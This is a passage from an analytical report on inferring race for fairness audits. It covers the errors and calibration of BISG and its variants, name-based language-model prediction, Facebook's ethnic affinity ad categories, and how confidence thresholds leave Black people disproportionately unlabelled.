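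The probabilities were also somewhat too high. They add up to 14,262 Black applicants, but only 11,871 applicants had reported being Black. Of the 2,229 people with a probability between 40% and 50%, only 33% were Black. The CFPB suggested that this was because mortgage applicants are more likely to be white than the general population, on which BISG bases its estimates. BISG seems to do better on voters. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found it reasonably well calibrated in North Carolina and Florida. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the results for voters that BISG is well calibrated for a particular company's customers.

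### When surname and location are not independent

BISG can also be wrong because it assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Dasanaike and Imai give the example of Asian Americans, among whom people of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese descent have different surnames and often live in different places. Greengard and Gelman showed in 2025 that this kind of dependence biases BISG's predictions for minority groups. They proposed correcting the bias with state voter files, which record surnames and addresses together.

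*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that when a woman takes her husband's surname, BISG in effect uses his name to predict her race. If a Black woman takes the surname Garcia when she marries, BISG will predict that she is Hispanic almost wherever she lives.

### People who get no prediction

The surname list leaves out about 10% of the population. The CFPB makes no prediction for these people and drops them from its analysis. It also drops anyone whose address it cannot match to a ZIP code or smaller area.

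In the CFPB's mortgage test, this removed 26,363 of 216,798 applications, or about 12%. Nearly all of them failed at the surname step, and only 66 failed because the software could not place the address. The share of address failures would probably be higher in messier data, since mortgage applicants have good reason to give an accurate address. The CFPB did not report the race of the people it dropped.

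In Tucker's terms, an unlisted surname is a gap in β, because the auditor knows the name but lacks information about other people who have it. An address that the software cannot place is a gap in X.

Other users of BISG keep people with unlisted surnames and give them the national racial mix in place of a surname probability. The surname then has no effect, and the prediction is the racial mix of the area. A person in an area that is 30% Black gets a 30% chance of being Black. These people therefore get a label, but a very uncertain one.

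Black Americans do not seem to be over-represented among people with unlisted surnames. Dasanaike and Imai matched two million voters in North Carolina and Florida to the 2020 surname list. Black voters made up 18% of those with listed surnames but only 11% of those with unlisted ones. Hispanic voters made up 10% and 31%, respectively. These results imply that the list misses about 8% of Black voters and 10% of white voters.

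Even the 8% may be too high for the CFPB's version, because the result depends on how an analyst treats double surnames. Dasanaike and Imai give three examples of Black voters with unlisted surnames, and all three surnames are hyphenated, one beginning with Johnson. The CFPB would have looked up the first half of each name and found a match.

Because Black people share surnames such as Smith and Johnson with many people of other races, these names are always on the surname list that BISG uses, but they are poor clues to race.

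### Error rates by income and neighbourhood

Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, tested BISG on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. They used a version that adds party registration to surname and census tract, and assigned each voter to the group with the highest probability.

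The overall error rate was about 15% in both Florida and North Carolina, but rates differed widely between groups. BISG misclassified about 7% of white voters, compared with 33.5% of Black voters in Florida and 34.1% in North Carolina. Hispanic voters had lower error rates than Black voters, at 15% in Florida and 24% in North Carolina. Asian voters had the highest rate in Florida, at 48%, and about the same rate as Black voters in North Carolina, at 34%. Distinctive surnames evidently do not guarantee accurate predictions for a small group.

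Errors in the opposite direction were rarer. BISG labelled only 3% of non-Black voters in Florida and 5% in North Carolina as Black. The usual mistake was labelling a Black person as white.

For Black voters, the error rate rose steeply with neighbourhood income. It approached 50% in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and 100% in the wealthiest tracts. The rate for Hispanic voters also rose with income, but less steeply. The rate for White voters tended to fall as income rose and was highest in the poorest tracts, though this pattern was weaker than the one for Black voters.

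Argyle and Barber attribute this to the racial mix of the neighbourhood rather than to income itself. When a surname is common among both Black and white people, BISG relies on the address, so it tends to misclassify people whose race differs from most of their neighbours'. BISG gives the Smith in the table above, who lives in an area that is 10% Black, a 16% chance of being Black, regardless of incomes there. If the wealthiest tracts have few Black residents, BISG will label almost all of those Black residents white.

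In North Carolina, 58% of Black voters lived in a tract where Black people were not the largest group, but only 33% of the voters whom BISG labelled Black did. An auditor who relies on these labels would therefore study a group that is more segregated and poorer than Black voters as a whole, which can distort the measured disparity.

Evidence from other states supports the explanation. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that BISG misclassified Black voters as white more often in politically active neighbourhoods in Florida and North Carolina, but less often in such neighbourhoods in Alabama and South Carolina. In the latter two states, the high-turnout neighbourhoods where Black voters live are mostly Black, which makes their Black residents easy for BISG to identify.

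Some of what Argyle and Barber count as errors are cases where BISG's probabilities were close. If BISG gives a Black voter a 48% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white, the voter is counted as white. Argyle and Barber acknowledge that using the probabilities themselves may be better for some purposes. But that would not help much in the wealthiest tracts, where BISG may give a Black person with an ordinary surname a very low probability of being Black.

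Argyle and Barber found that minority women were especially difficult to classify. They attribute this to women changing their surnames at marriage and to differences in interracial marriage rates between groups.

### First names and corrected counts

BIFSG, a version of BISG that Ioan Voicu published in 2018, also uses first names. It multiplies in P(f | r), the share of each group who have the first name f. If Marcus's first name is five times as common among Black people as among white people, the odds that he is Black rise from 1:1 to 5:1, and the probability from 50% to 83%.

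BIFSG needs a stronger assumption than BISG. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains, first name, surname and location must all be independent given race. This is probably not quite true, since parents often choose a first name to suit the surname or a family tradition.

Using first names also requires a table of first names by race, which the Census Bureau did not publish until April 2026. The list in its *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 53,615 first names, each held by at least 100 people. Dasanaike and Imai found that first names improved predictions for every group when the surname was unlisted, and that they helped less when it was listed.

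The new list omits Black people's first names more often than white people's. Among the voters with listed surnames in Dasanaike and Imai's data, about 14% of Black voters had a first name that was not on the list, compared with between 1% and 2% of white voters. BIFSG ignores an unlisted first name and uses only surname and address. This loses useful information, because more than half of the voters with a common surname and an unlisted first name were Black.

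Correcting the census counts seems to help less. In 2022, Imai and colleagues published fBISG, a version that allows for errors in the census data and can also use first and middle names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports figures from earlier work by Lee and Velez, in which fBISG was right for 85.4% of a set of local elected officials and ordinary BISG for 84.5%. About 65% of the officials were white, so the overall gain could hide a larger one for Black officials.

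### Machine learning

Argyle and Barber tried to correct BISG's errors with a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many simple decision trees. They gave it the BISG probabilities, each voter's party, sex, age and history of political donations, and the income and racial make-up of the neighbourhood. They also weighted mistakes about smaller groups more heavily.

The share of Black voters placed in the wrong group fell from 34% to 27% in North Carolina and from 34% to 23% in Florida. In North Carolina tracts with median incomes of roughly $80,000 to $100,000, the error rate fell by nearly half. But the model mislabelled slightly more white voters, 8% instead of 7%, and still made many mistakes about Black voters in the wealthiest tracts. Someone auditing a lender would also lack many of the model's inputs, because they are unlikely to know how borrowers vote or which candidates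 they support.

Dasanaike and Imai instead improved how names are used to predict race. They used text embeddings, which turn each name into a long list of numbers so that names with similar spellings or origins get similar lists. A neural network learned from the census tables how these numbers relate to race, so it could estimate probabilities for names missing from the tables. A stronger version learned from the full names of two million voters in four Southern states, so it could also use combinations of first, middle and last names. They tested this version in two other states, North Carolina and Florida.

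The full-name version was much more accurate for voters with unlisted surnames. Ordinary BISG's estimates of the Black share of these voters in each North Carolina tract were off by 10.0 percentage points on average, compared with 5.3 points for the full-name version. Across all voters, the average error fell only from 7.9 to 7.5 points, because the method left the predictions for listed surnames unchanged.

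Dasanaike and Imai also suggest that BISG's errors on Black people in wealthy areas come largely from the national racial mix it uses for unlisted surnames. Their evidence covers only voters with unlisted surnames, for whom using full names greatly weakened the link between errors and income. But about 92% of the Black voters in their data had a listed surname, and BISG doesn't use the national mix for them. BISG classifies a Black person named Johnson in a wealthy white suburb as white because Johnson is a common name among white people too.

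Applying the full-name model to everyone, including people with listed surnames, addresses that problem more directly. Dasanaike and Imai tried this and found a modest further improvement for most groups and income levels.

### Language models

Large language models can predict race from a full name without a census table. In January 2026 Dasanaike gave several models a voter's name and county and asked them to choose the voter's race from a list. The test used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

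The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, correctly identified 82% of Black voters in Florida and 80% in North Carolina, compared with 49% and 53% for BISG. Gemini was about as accurate as BISG for white voters, so its higher accuracy for Black voters did not come from labelling many more white people as Black.

The comparison understates how well BISG can perform, because Dasanaike gave it only the county. A county can contain both Black and white neighbourhoods, and address is the most useful information BISG has for identifying Black people. Argyle and Barber's version, which used census tracts and party registration, identified about 66% of Black voters in the same two states. The language model's advantage is probably closer to 15 percentage points than to 30.

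Most of that advantage seems to come from first names. Dasanaike found that removing the first name lowered Gemini's accuracy across all four groups in Florida from 84% to 76%, while removing the county instead lowered it only to 83%. A model that relies on first names should do better than BISG with Black people in white neighbourhoods, but probably worse with Black people whose first names are common among white people.

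The other models varied widely. GPT-4o identified 72% of Black voters in Florida, but GPT-4.1-mini identified only 49%, no better than BISG with county data. Some models may have been trained on North Carolina's voter file, since the state publishes it online. Florida's file is harder to obtain, and Gemini did equally well there, so such training probably does not explain Gemini's results.

Language models reduce but do not eliminate the errors in wealthy neighbourhoods. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* found that using Gemini instead of BISG roughly halved the link between neighbourhood income and the misclassification of Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. This comparison is fairer because it measures income by ZIP code and census tract and covers more states.

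For an auditor, the main drawback of Dasanaike's approach is that the model returns a category rather than a probability. BISG would show that Marcus is a 50–50 case. A language model's answer of "Black" may be right, but an auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether it was based on strong evidence or was close to a guess.

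## Predicting race from online behaviour

A social network can guess a user's race from the pages they like and the groups they join, without a surname or an address. Facebook did something close to this from 2014 to 2020 with its "ethnic affinity" categories. Ads aimed at users with a Black affinity reached more people where more Black people lived, but many Black users seem to have had no label. One plausible explanation is that Facebook recognised people with distinctive tastes and missed those who liked the same things as everyone else, but the evidence for this is indirect. By 2020, the label also covered almost as large a share of white voters as of Black voters in North Carolina.

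### Facebook's ethnic affinity categories

Facebook introduced the affinity categories in November 2014, according to The Washington Times (2016). Advertisers could choose users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity, but there was no white category. Facebook inferred affinity from what users did on the site rather than asking their race, and it listed languages, likes and group membership among the signals.

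Facebook maintained that affinity was not race. Its marketing material, reproduced in the Center for Digital Democracy's *So called affinity marketing really racial and ethnic profiling and targeting*, describes the Hispanic group as people likely to respond well to Hispanic content, whatever their ethnicity. By that definition, labelling a white gospel fan African American is a mistake only if someone uses the label as a proxy for race.

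After journalists showed that they could hide housing ads from Black users, Facebook renamed the ad categories that allowed this "multicultural affinity". Facebook's *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017) announced that advertisers could no longer exclude these groups but could still target them. Facebook announced the end of the categories on 11 August 2020. The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) notes that this came a week after the outlet asked about a job ad aimed at people under 55 with an African American affinity.

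According to the same article, two journalists who were not Black had found themselves in the African American category in 2015. Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019) suggests that such cases were common. In its survey, 963 American users looked up their own labels. Facebook had given 21% of them an affinity label, and 43% of those labels were African American. Across the three categories, 57% of labelled users said they belonged to their assigned group and 39% said they did not. Pew did not report how many Black users had no label.

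### The 2017 ad study

The most detailed evidence comes from Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*. For one week in August 2017, they bought identical-looking Facebook ads for a government website about federal careers. They ran separate campaigns for each of the three affinity groups and for users in none of them, and split each audience by sex and age (20–24 and 25–29). They chose this age group partly because nearly all young adults used Facebook or Instagram, so census counts were a reasonable guide to the size of the potential audience.

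The ads reached more than 531,000 people. Facebook reported how many people saw each ad in each of 192 media markets, but not who they were.

The number of people each campaign reached closely followed the size of the matching local population. A campaign aimed at Black affinity reached about 1.9 more people a day for every additional 1,000 Black residents of the targeted age and sex, compared with about 0.05 more for every additional 1,000 residents of other races. The Asian, Hispanic and no-affinity campaigns also reached more people where the matching group was larger.

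The Black affinity ads reached more people per Black resident in states where slavery was legal at the start of the Civil War. On average, they reached about 2.3 people a day per 1,000 Black residents, and the rate was about 0.2 higher in the former slave states, a difference of roughly 8%. The no-affinity ads reached about as many people per resident in both sets of states, while the ads for the three other audiences, taken together, reached fewer per resident in the former slave states.

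In August 2019 the researchers also collected Facebook's estimates of how many people advertisers could reach in each state. The Black affinity audience was on average 134% of the Black population of the same age and sex in the former slave states, and 88% elsewhere. Facebook's estimates for all users matched the census in both sets of states.

### Why distinctive users are easier to label

Matthew and colleagues argue that Facebook could identify Black users more easily where their tastes differed more from other people's. Precision and recall help explain why this matters. Precision is the accuracy of a particular label, such as Black affinity, and recall is the share of the group that receives it.

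In a hypothetical town, 130 of the 1,000 Facebook users are Black. Forty users like a page about products for Black hair, and 38 of them are Black. Another 60 like a television channel with a mostly Black audience, and 42 of them are Black. The other 900 like only pages that are popular with everyone, and 50 of them are Black.

| Who gets the label | People labelled | Black people labelled | Precision | Recall |
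|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans of the hair page | 40 | 38 | 95% | 29% |
| Fans of the hair page or the channel | 100 | 80 | 80% | 62% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 130 | 13% | 100% |

If Facebook wants at least 90% of its labels to be right, it can label only the fans of the hair page, which leaves 92 of the 130 Black users without a label. Labelling the channel's fans too would find 42 more Black users but mislabel 18 other people. If Marcus likes only a football team and a pizza chain, he is one of the 50 Black users who like neither the hair page nor the channel, and Facebook cannot label him on this evidence without also labelling 850 people who are not Black.

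In a second town with the same number of Black users, 60 of whom like the hair page, the same rule would find 46% of the Black users instead of 29%. Facebook would report a much larger Black audience there, although the Black population is the same.

The pages that Facebook associated with Black affinity fit this account. Facebook's affinity score measured how much more popular a page was with a chosen audience than with users in general. Among men aged 20–24 with a Black affinity, the top page belonged to WaveBuilder, a hair care brand, with a score of 212. Some other high-scoring pages had no obvious link to race, such as those for Irish Spring soap and the retailer Champs Sports. The highest-scoring pages tended to have smaller audiences, so a system that relied on them would miss most of the group.

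In the former slave states, more pages had high scores for Black affinity users, and the largest of these pages reached more people relative to the Black population. Matthew and colleagues suggest that where Black people make up more of the population, they are more likely to form communities with shared interests, and that these interests then appear in their likes. BISG also works best for Black people in heavily Black neighbourhoods.

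### Testing the explanation

The page scores are weaker evidence than they look because they compare users whom Facebook had already labelled as Black to everyone else, including Black users without a label. The scores therefore show what labelled users had in common, which may not distinguish Black users in general.

Unless Facebook counted some people more than once, an audience equal to 134% of the Black population must include people who are not Black, and they would make up about a quarter of it even if every Black resident had the label. So Facebook may have found more Black users in the former slave states, or it may have given the label to more white users there, perhaps because they liked the same musicians and local pages as their Black neighbours. Ad reach figures are not enough to tell which happened.

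Missing data may also exaggerate the difference. Facebook gave no estimate for 24 of the 200 combinations of state, age and sex, and the researchers counted these as zero. If all 24 were outside the former slave states, leaving them out would raise the 88% figure to about 107%. That would shrink the gap considerably but not close it.

Competition between advertisers could also explain the reach results. Facebook sells ad space by auction, so a fixed budget buys more where fewer companies want the same users. Matthew and colleagues found almost no difference in the cost per click for Black affinity users, which averaged about $1.54. But they could compare costs only where someone had clicked, which left 291 observations out of 5,376. The estimate is so imprecise that clicks in the former slave states could have been 8% cheaper, a difference about as large as the gap in reach. The audience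 estimates answer this objection better because they do not depend on who won the auctions.

The researchers also checked whether economic differences explained the gap. Controlling for the share of college graduates or of people on low incomes barely changed it. Controlling for unemployment widened it from about 0.20 to 0.29 people per 1,000. Controlling for income mobility, meaning how far children from poorer families rise, narrowed it slightly, to 0.16.

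Only the Black share of the local population made the gap disappear. This supports the idea that larger Black communities have more distinctive tastes, but the pattern is uneven. Reach per Black resident was higher in markets that were 5–10% Black than in those that were 10–20% Black. It was highest in markets above 20%, but all of those were in former slave states, so the data cannot separate the effect of a large Black population from anything else those places share.

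Income also matters in a way the explanation does not predict. When the researchers divided the markets by their share of low-income residents, the gap was 0.58 in the poorer half and close to zero in the other. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Experian's records, which were less complete in poor areas. The two patterns can differ because a person with a thin credit file may still like many pages on Facebook.

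*How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, by Zang, provides the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with a strict classifier. In January 2020 Zang uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose race was known, to Facebook's ad planning tool. The tool estimated how many people on each list an ad would reach in a day, both overall and among only those Facebook labelled as having an African American affinity. The label covered 43% of the Black voters Facebook could reach and 39% of the white voters. It was therefore almost useless for identifying Black voters, who made up 26% of the Black and white voters with the label and 24% of all those the tool could reach.

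A system designed to keep false positives low would not produce these results. Facebook may have loosened its definition after 2017. Pew's figures imply that about 9% of American users had the African American label in 2018, whereas the national audience that Zang recorded in 2020 was 2.49 times the Black adult population. The distinctiveness explanation may fit the earlier label but not the later one. The later label still left out 57% of the Black voters.

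After Facebook ended the category, advertisers could still target an interest called "African-American Culture". The Markup searched for this and similar interests and found ads from companies such as Family Dollar and Hennessy (*Facebook got rid of racial ad categories or did it*, 2021). In Zang's January 2021 test, the interest covered 37% of Black voters and 8% of white voters, making it a better proxy for race than the discontinued category. Yet Facebook estimated the interest's national audience at 2.26 times the Black adult population, more than double what the North Carolina results suggest. This discrepancy is a reason to treat all of Facebook's audience estimates with caution, including those from 2019.

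A missing affinity label would be worse for an auditor than an explicit "unknown", because Facebook had no white category and unlabelled Black users fell into the same group as most white users. The Black users who did have a label might also be unrepresentative. Matthew and colleagues warn that a proxy that mostly identifies better-off members of a minority can hide unequal treatment, while one that mostly identifies worse-off members can show a gap that does not exist for the group as a whole.

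### Guessing race from what people write

Language models can also guess race from a person's writing, but they seem to recognise few Black authors from short posts. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to infer an author's demographics from the text of a post alone. The study used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their race in a survey.

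Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 96% of white authors but only 17% of Black authors. Its overall accuracy was 79%, about what it would have scored by answering "white" every time. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to guess in most cases. The test was hard because the average post was only 92 characters long, and a platform that holds years of someone's posts has far more text to analyse. The test also included only about 86 Black authors.

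Some models answer "white" even when they have no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no clue to the writer's race and asked whether the writer was Black or white. When models guessed, they overwhelmingly chose white. One answer was that a person asking about cruises was probably white because white people take more cruises. GPT-5 almost always declined to answer. The questions had no real authors to check against, so the test cannot measure accuracy, but it shows that a model may label a writer "white" instead of "unknown" when information is missing.

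*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found errors in predicting gender similar to those the distinctiveness explanation predicts. A model that guessed people's gender from their chatbot conversations correctly identified 89% of men but only 50% of women. It often misclassified women as men when they asked about software or finance. The study did not test race, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

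A model that cannot identify an author's race may still treat Black authors differently. Pagan and colleagues also asked the three models to recommend posts, again from the text alone. Black authors' share of the recommended posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the posts the models did not recommend. Much of this gap seems to come from the models' preferences for certain topics and styles, such as news and longer posts. After the researchers controlled for these, the gap remained statistically significant only for Claude.

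## How a confidence threshold produces unknown users

A confidence threshold is the minimum probability at which a system assigns a label. It can leave Black people unknown far more often than white people, even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In the CFPB's test on mortgage applicants, an 80% threshold would have left at least 41% of Black applicants without a label, compared with about 10% of white applicants.

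### The threshold rule

The system assigns a person the most probable category if its probability is at least the threshold, τ (the Greek letter tau). Otherwise it returns "unknown". If τ is 0.8, a person with an 82% chance of being Black gets the label "Black", while Marcus, at 50%, stays unknown. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) define nearly the same rule for lending audits and note that the audit then leaves out everyone without a label.

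Some analysts check for one group at a time and count everyone below the threshold as a non-member. The CFPB gives the example of two people whose chances of being Black are 82% and 53%. With this method, an 80% threshold treats the first as certainly Black and the second as certainly not Black. The second person's race is still just as uncertain, but readers of the results can't see that.

The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with no label. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces this idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 assigned a penalty to not answering. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for an "unknown". A label with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so it is worth assigning when 1 − p is at most c, which means p is at least 1 − c. A threshold of 80% therefore makes sense if a wrong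 label is five times as bad as no label. A shoe shop that loses little by showing an ad to the wrong gender might prefer a threshold close to 50%. This calculation includes no penalty for leaving more of one group unlabelled than another.

A company can also choose τ based on the share of users it wants to label. To label 80% of them, it ranks users from highest to lowest confidence and sets τ at the confidence of the last user in the top 80%.

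### An example with three areas

Suppose an analyst must guess whether each of 13,000 people is Black or white, knowing only which of three areas each person lives in.

| Area | People | Probability of being Black | Black residents | White residents | Result at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 | Black |
| B | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Unknown |
| C | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 9,500 | White |

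These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the rule labels 37.5% of the 2,400 Black people correctly, leaves 41.7% unknown and labels 20.8% white. It labels 89.6% of the 10,600 white people correctly and leaves 9.4% unknown. Half of the unknown people are Black, compared with 18% of the population.

The rule labels 85% of people, and about 95% of those labels are correct, so an analyst who looked only at the overall results would see little wrong.

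The next table shows what happens at other thresholds. At τ = 0.5, area B is a tie, so the analyst tosses a coin for each resident.

| τ | Black people: correct | Unknown | Labelled white | White people: correct | Unknown | Labelled Black | Accuracy of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 0% | 41.7% | 94.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 87.7% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
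| 0.93 | 0% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% | 95.0% |
| 0.96 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | No labels |

Raising the confidence threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.8 removes about 1,000 wrong labels and about 1,000 correct ones in area B. Raising it further to 0.93 improves accuracy by only half a percentage point and leaves nobody labelled "Black".

The system labels the 500 Black residents of area C "white" at every threshold up to 95%. A threshold prevents a wrong guess only when the system's confidence is low, and its confidence for area C is high. In real data, their counterparts would include the Black residents of wealthy white neighbourhoods whom BISG labels white.

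### Why calibration does not prevent the gap

In the example, 42% of Black people live in the area where the probability is 50%, compared with 9% of white people. This can happen even when the probabilities are calibrated, because calibration does not require equal shares of Black and white people to get probabilities that clear the threshold.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that a single threshold gives all groups the same coverage at every setting only if confidence scores have the same distribution in each group. If the distributions differ, coverage may still be equal at a particular threshold. The proof relies on overall coverage being a weighted average of the groups' coverage, which can equal the lowest group's coverage only if all groups have the same coverage.

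A system's confidence about a person's race probably depends on what that race is, partly because the groups differ so much in size. In the 2010 census figures that the CFPB cites, 67% of American adults were white and 12% were Black. Suppose a system starts from those shares and then uses a person's name and address to update them. To be 80% confident that someone is white, it needs clues that are about twice as common among white people as among everyone else, but to be 80% confident that someone is Black, it needs clues that are about 29 times as common among Black people as among everyone else.

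Names also differ in how much they reveal about race. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* points out that a 90% threshold keeps Washington and drops Lee, whose bearers are 44% Asian, 37% white and 17% Black. An analyst who uses one threshold for all names assumes that names are about equally distinctive in every racial group.

A threshold can also leave more Black users with an unknown gender, which is Denise's problem rather than Marcus's. Suppose a platform can predict gender with 85% confidence after a month of browsing but only 65% after a few days, and both figures are right for Black and white users alike. If 70% of white users and 50% of Black users have a month of browsing on record (these shares are invented), an 80% threshold leaves 30% of white users and 50% of Black users with no gender label.

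Poor calibration can create more unknown users. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) distinguish calibration across a whole population from calibration within each group, and note that developers rarely check either. Suppose a system gives each user in a group of Black users a 75% chance of being female, when 85% of them are women. An 80% threshold would leave them all unknown, although the evidence justifies a label. Better modelling could fix this kind of gap, but not the one in the three-area example.

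### The CFPB's mortgage applicants

The CFPB's 2014 test shows the effect of a threshold on real BISG probabilities. Its appendix counts applicants in bands of ten percentage points, so several thresholds can be compared. The last column gives the share of the 11,871 self-reported Black applicants that each threshold found.

| Threshold | Labelled Black | Correct labels | Accuracy of the label | Share of Black applicants found |
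|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,714 | 7,094 | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 6,617 | 5,593 | 85% | 47% |
| 80% | 5,210 | 4,630 | 89% | 39% |
| 90% | 3,693 | 3,408 | 92% | 29% |

An auditor who used the 80% threshold would count 5,210 Black applicants, which is 56% too low, whereas adding up the probabilities gives 14,262, which is 20% too high. The threshold's undercount is smaller for other large groups, at 25% for Hispanic applicants, 14% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 9% for white applicants.

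A stricter threshold is costly here. Going from 80% to 90% avoids 295 wrong "Black" labels but loses 1,222 correct ones.

The CFPB did not report how many people of each race would be unknown at an 80% threshold, but its tables give a minimum for Black applicants. Anyone whose probability of being Black is between 20% and 80% cannot reach 80% for any group, and 4,834 Black applicants, or 41%, were in that range. At most another 20% got a wrong label. Of white applicants, 88% had at least an 80% probability of being white and about 1% reached 80% for another group, so about 10% would be unknown. The simple three-area example gives similar results.

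### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

A selective classifier is a model that can decline to answer, or "abstain". Abstaining usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, asked whether this holds for every group.

The researchers trained models on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. In each, a clue worked for most cases but failed for some. For example, many patients with fluid around a lung have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated. As they raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but on one set of photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell. On the sentence pairs, when the model answered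 only half the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

Each prediction can be given a score equal to its confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. A threshold removes the predictions whose scores are closest to zero, whether positive or negative. If most of a group's scores are well above zero, this removes a large share of its errors and few of its correct answers. In a group with mostly negative scores, it removes a large share of the correct answers and leaves the confident errors. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if the model was right about at least half of the group without a threshold, and reduces it otherwise.

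The worst-performing group can therefore improve and still fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-performing group than the hypothetical ones did.

In the three-area example, raising the confidence threshold τ first slightly narrows the gap in label accuracy between Black and white people, then widens it to 100 percentage points. Among Black people with a label, the label is correct for 58% at τ = 0.5, 64% at τ = 0.8 and none at τ = 0.93. Among white people with a label, the figures are 94%, 99% and 100%.

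Abstaining did much less harm when a model was about equally accurate for every group to begin with. Jones and colleagues achieved this by training models to reduce the error of whichever group had the highest error. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy even for the groups with the lowest accuracy. But this training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, so a platform that wanted its gender labels to work equally well for Black and white users would first need data on users' race.

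Later researchers have tried to change when a model abstains. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested a model that predicts income. When the model abstained only on its least certain predictions, its false negative rates for white men and Black women still differed by 40 percentage points. When it also rejected predictions that were likely to be unfair, the largest difference between groups was 20 points. Abstaining based on uncertainty alone was slightly more accurate overall. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence thresholds affect small subgroups most, and proposes using evidence from the larger groups that contain them.

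Changing the measure of confidence may also help, though not reliably. Sahoo and colleagues tested three image models on photographs of birds, with thresholds meant to label 80% of them. With the usual measure, coverage of the worst-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. A second measure cut this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On another set of images, the second measure raised errors by about 4 points and reduced the gap much less. For one model, it did no better than adding random noise to the confidence scores, which evens out coverage by making the choice of which images to label more arbitrary.

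Most of these experiments are about images or text rather than demographic labels. They are good evidence that a neutral threshold can favour some groups, but the effect could be much larger or smaller on an advertising platform.

### Alternatives to a single threshold

An analyst can avoid unknown users by giving everyone the most probable label. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* did this with BISG and broke ties at random. The drawback is that people for whom the evidence is weak mostly end up in the largest group.

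*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial file of North Carolina voters from TargetSmart, a company that supplies data to political campaigns. Labelling every voter with their most probable race, with no confidence threshold, counted 28% fewer Black voters than had reported being Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. About 16 percentage points of this came from probabilities that were too low, and the other 12 from turning probabilities into labels.

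Better calibration would not eliminate the 12 points. Dong and colleagues proved that always guessing can overcount the largest group by up to the model's average error, even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. There is no bias if the clues identify everyone perfectly, but if they contain no information, everyone gets the most common label.

An 80% threshold made the undercount worse. It raised accuracy from 84% to 93% but left 32% of the voters unlabelled, and the labelled voters were less representative. The differences between each group's share of the labels and its true share added up to 15 percentage points when every voter was labelled and 35 with the threshold. The same thing happened with a version of BISG that was well calibrated for Black and white voters. The threshold left 47% of voters unlabelled, and the total difference rose from 21 points to 42.

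An analyst who only needs totals can add up the probabilities without labelling anyone. In the three-area example, this gives exactly 2,400 Black people. The CFPB uses probabilities this way in its analyses, and so does *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, which notes that BISG was not designed to assign a race to individual records. The probabilities must be well calibrated, as the CFPB's overcount of Black applicants shows. This method is also less useful to an advertiser, who has to decide whether a particular person sees an ad.

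Dong and colleagues propose choosing everyone's labels together so that the number in each group matches the sum of the probabilities. In the three-area example, the analyst would label everyone in area A and 1,400 people in area B as Black. The total would be right, and the labels would be as accurate on average as if the analyst always guessed. But people in area B with identical evidence would get different labels, and 800 of the 2,400 people labelled Black would be white. In North Carolina, matching the totals lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%, whereas assigning labels at random according to each person's probabilities lowered it to 77.6%.

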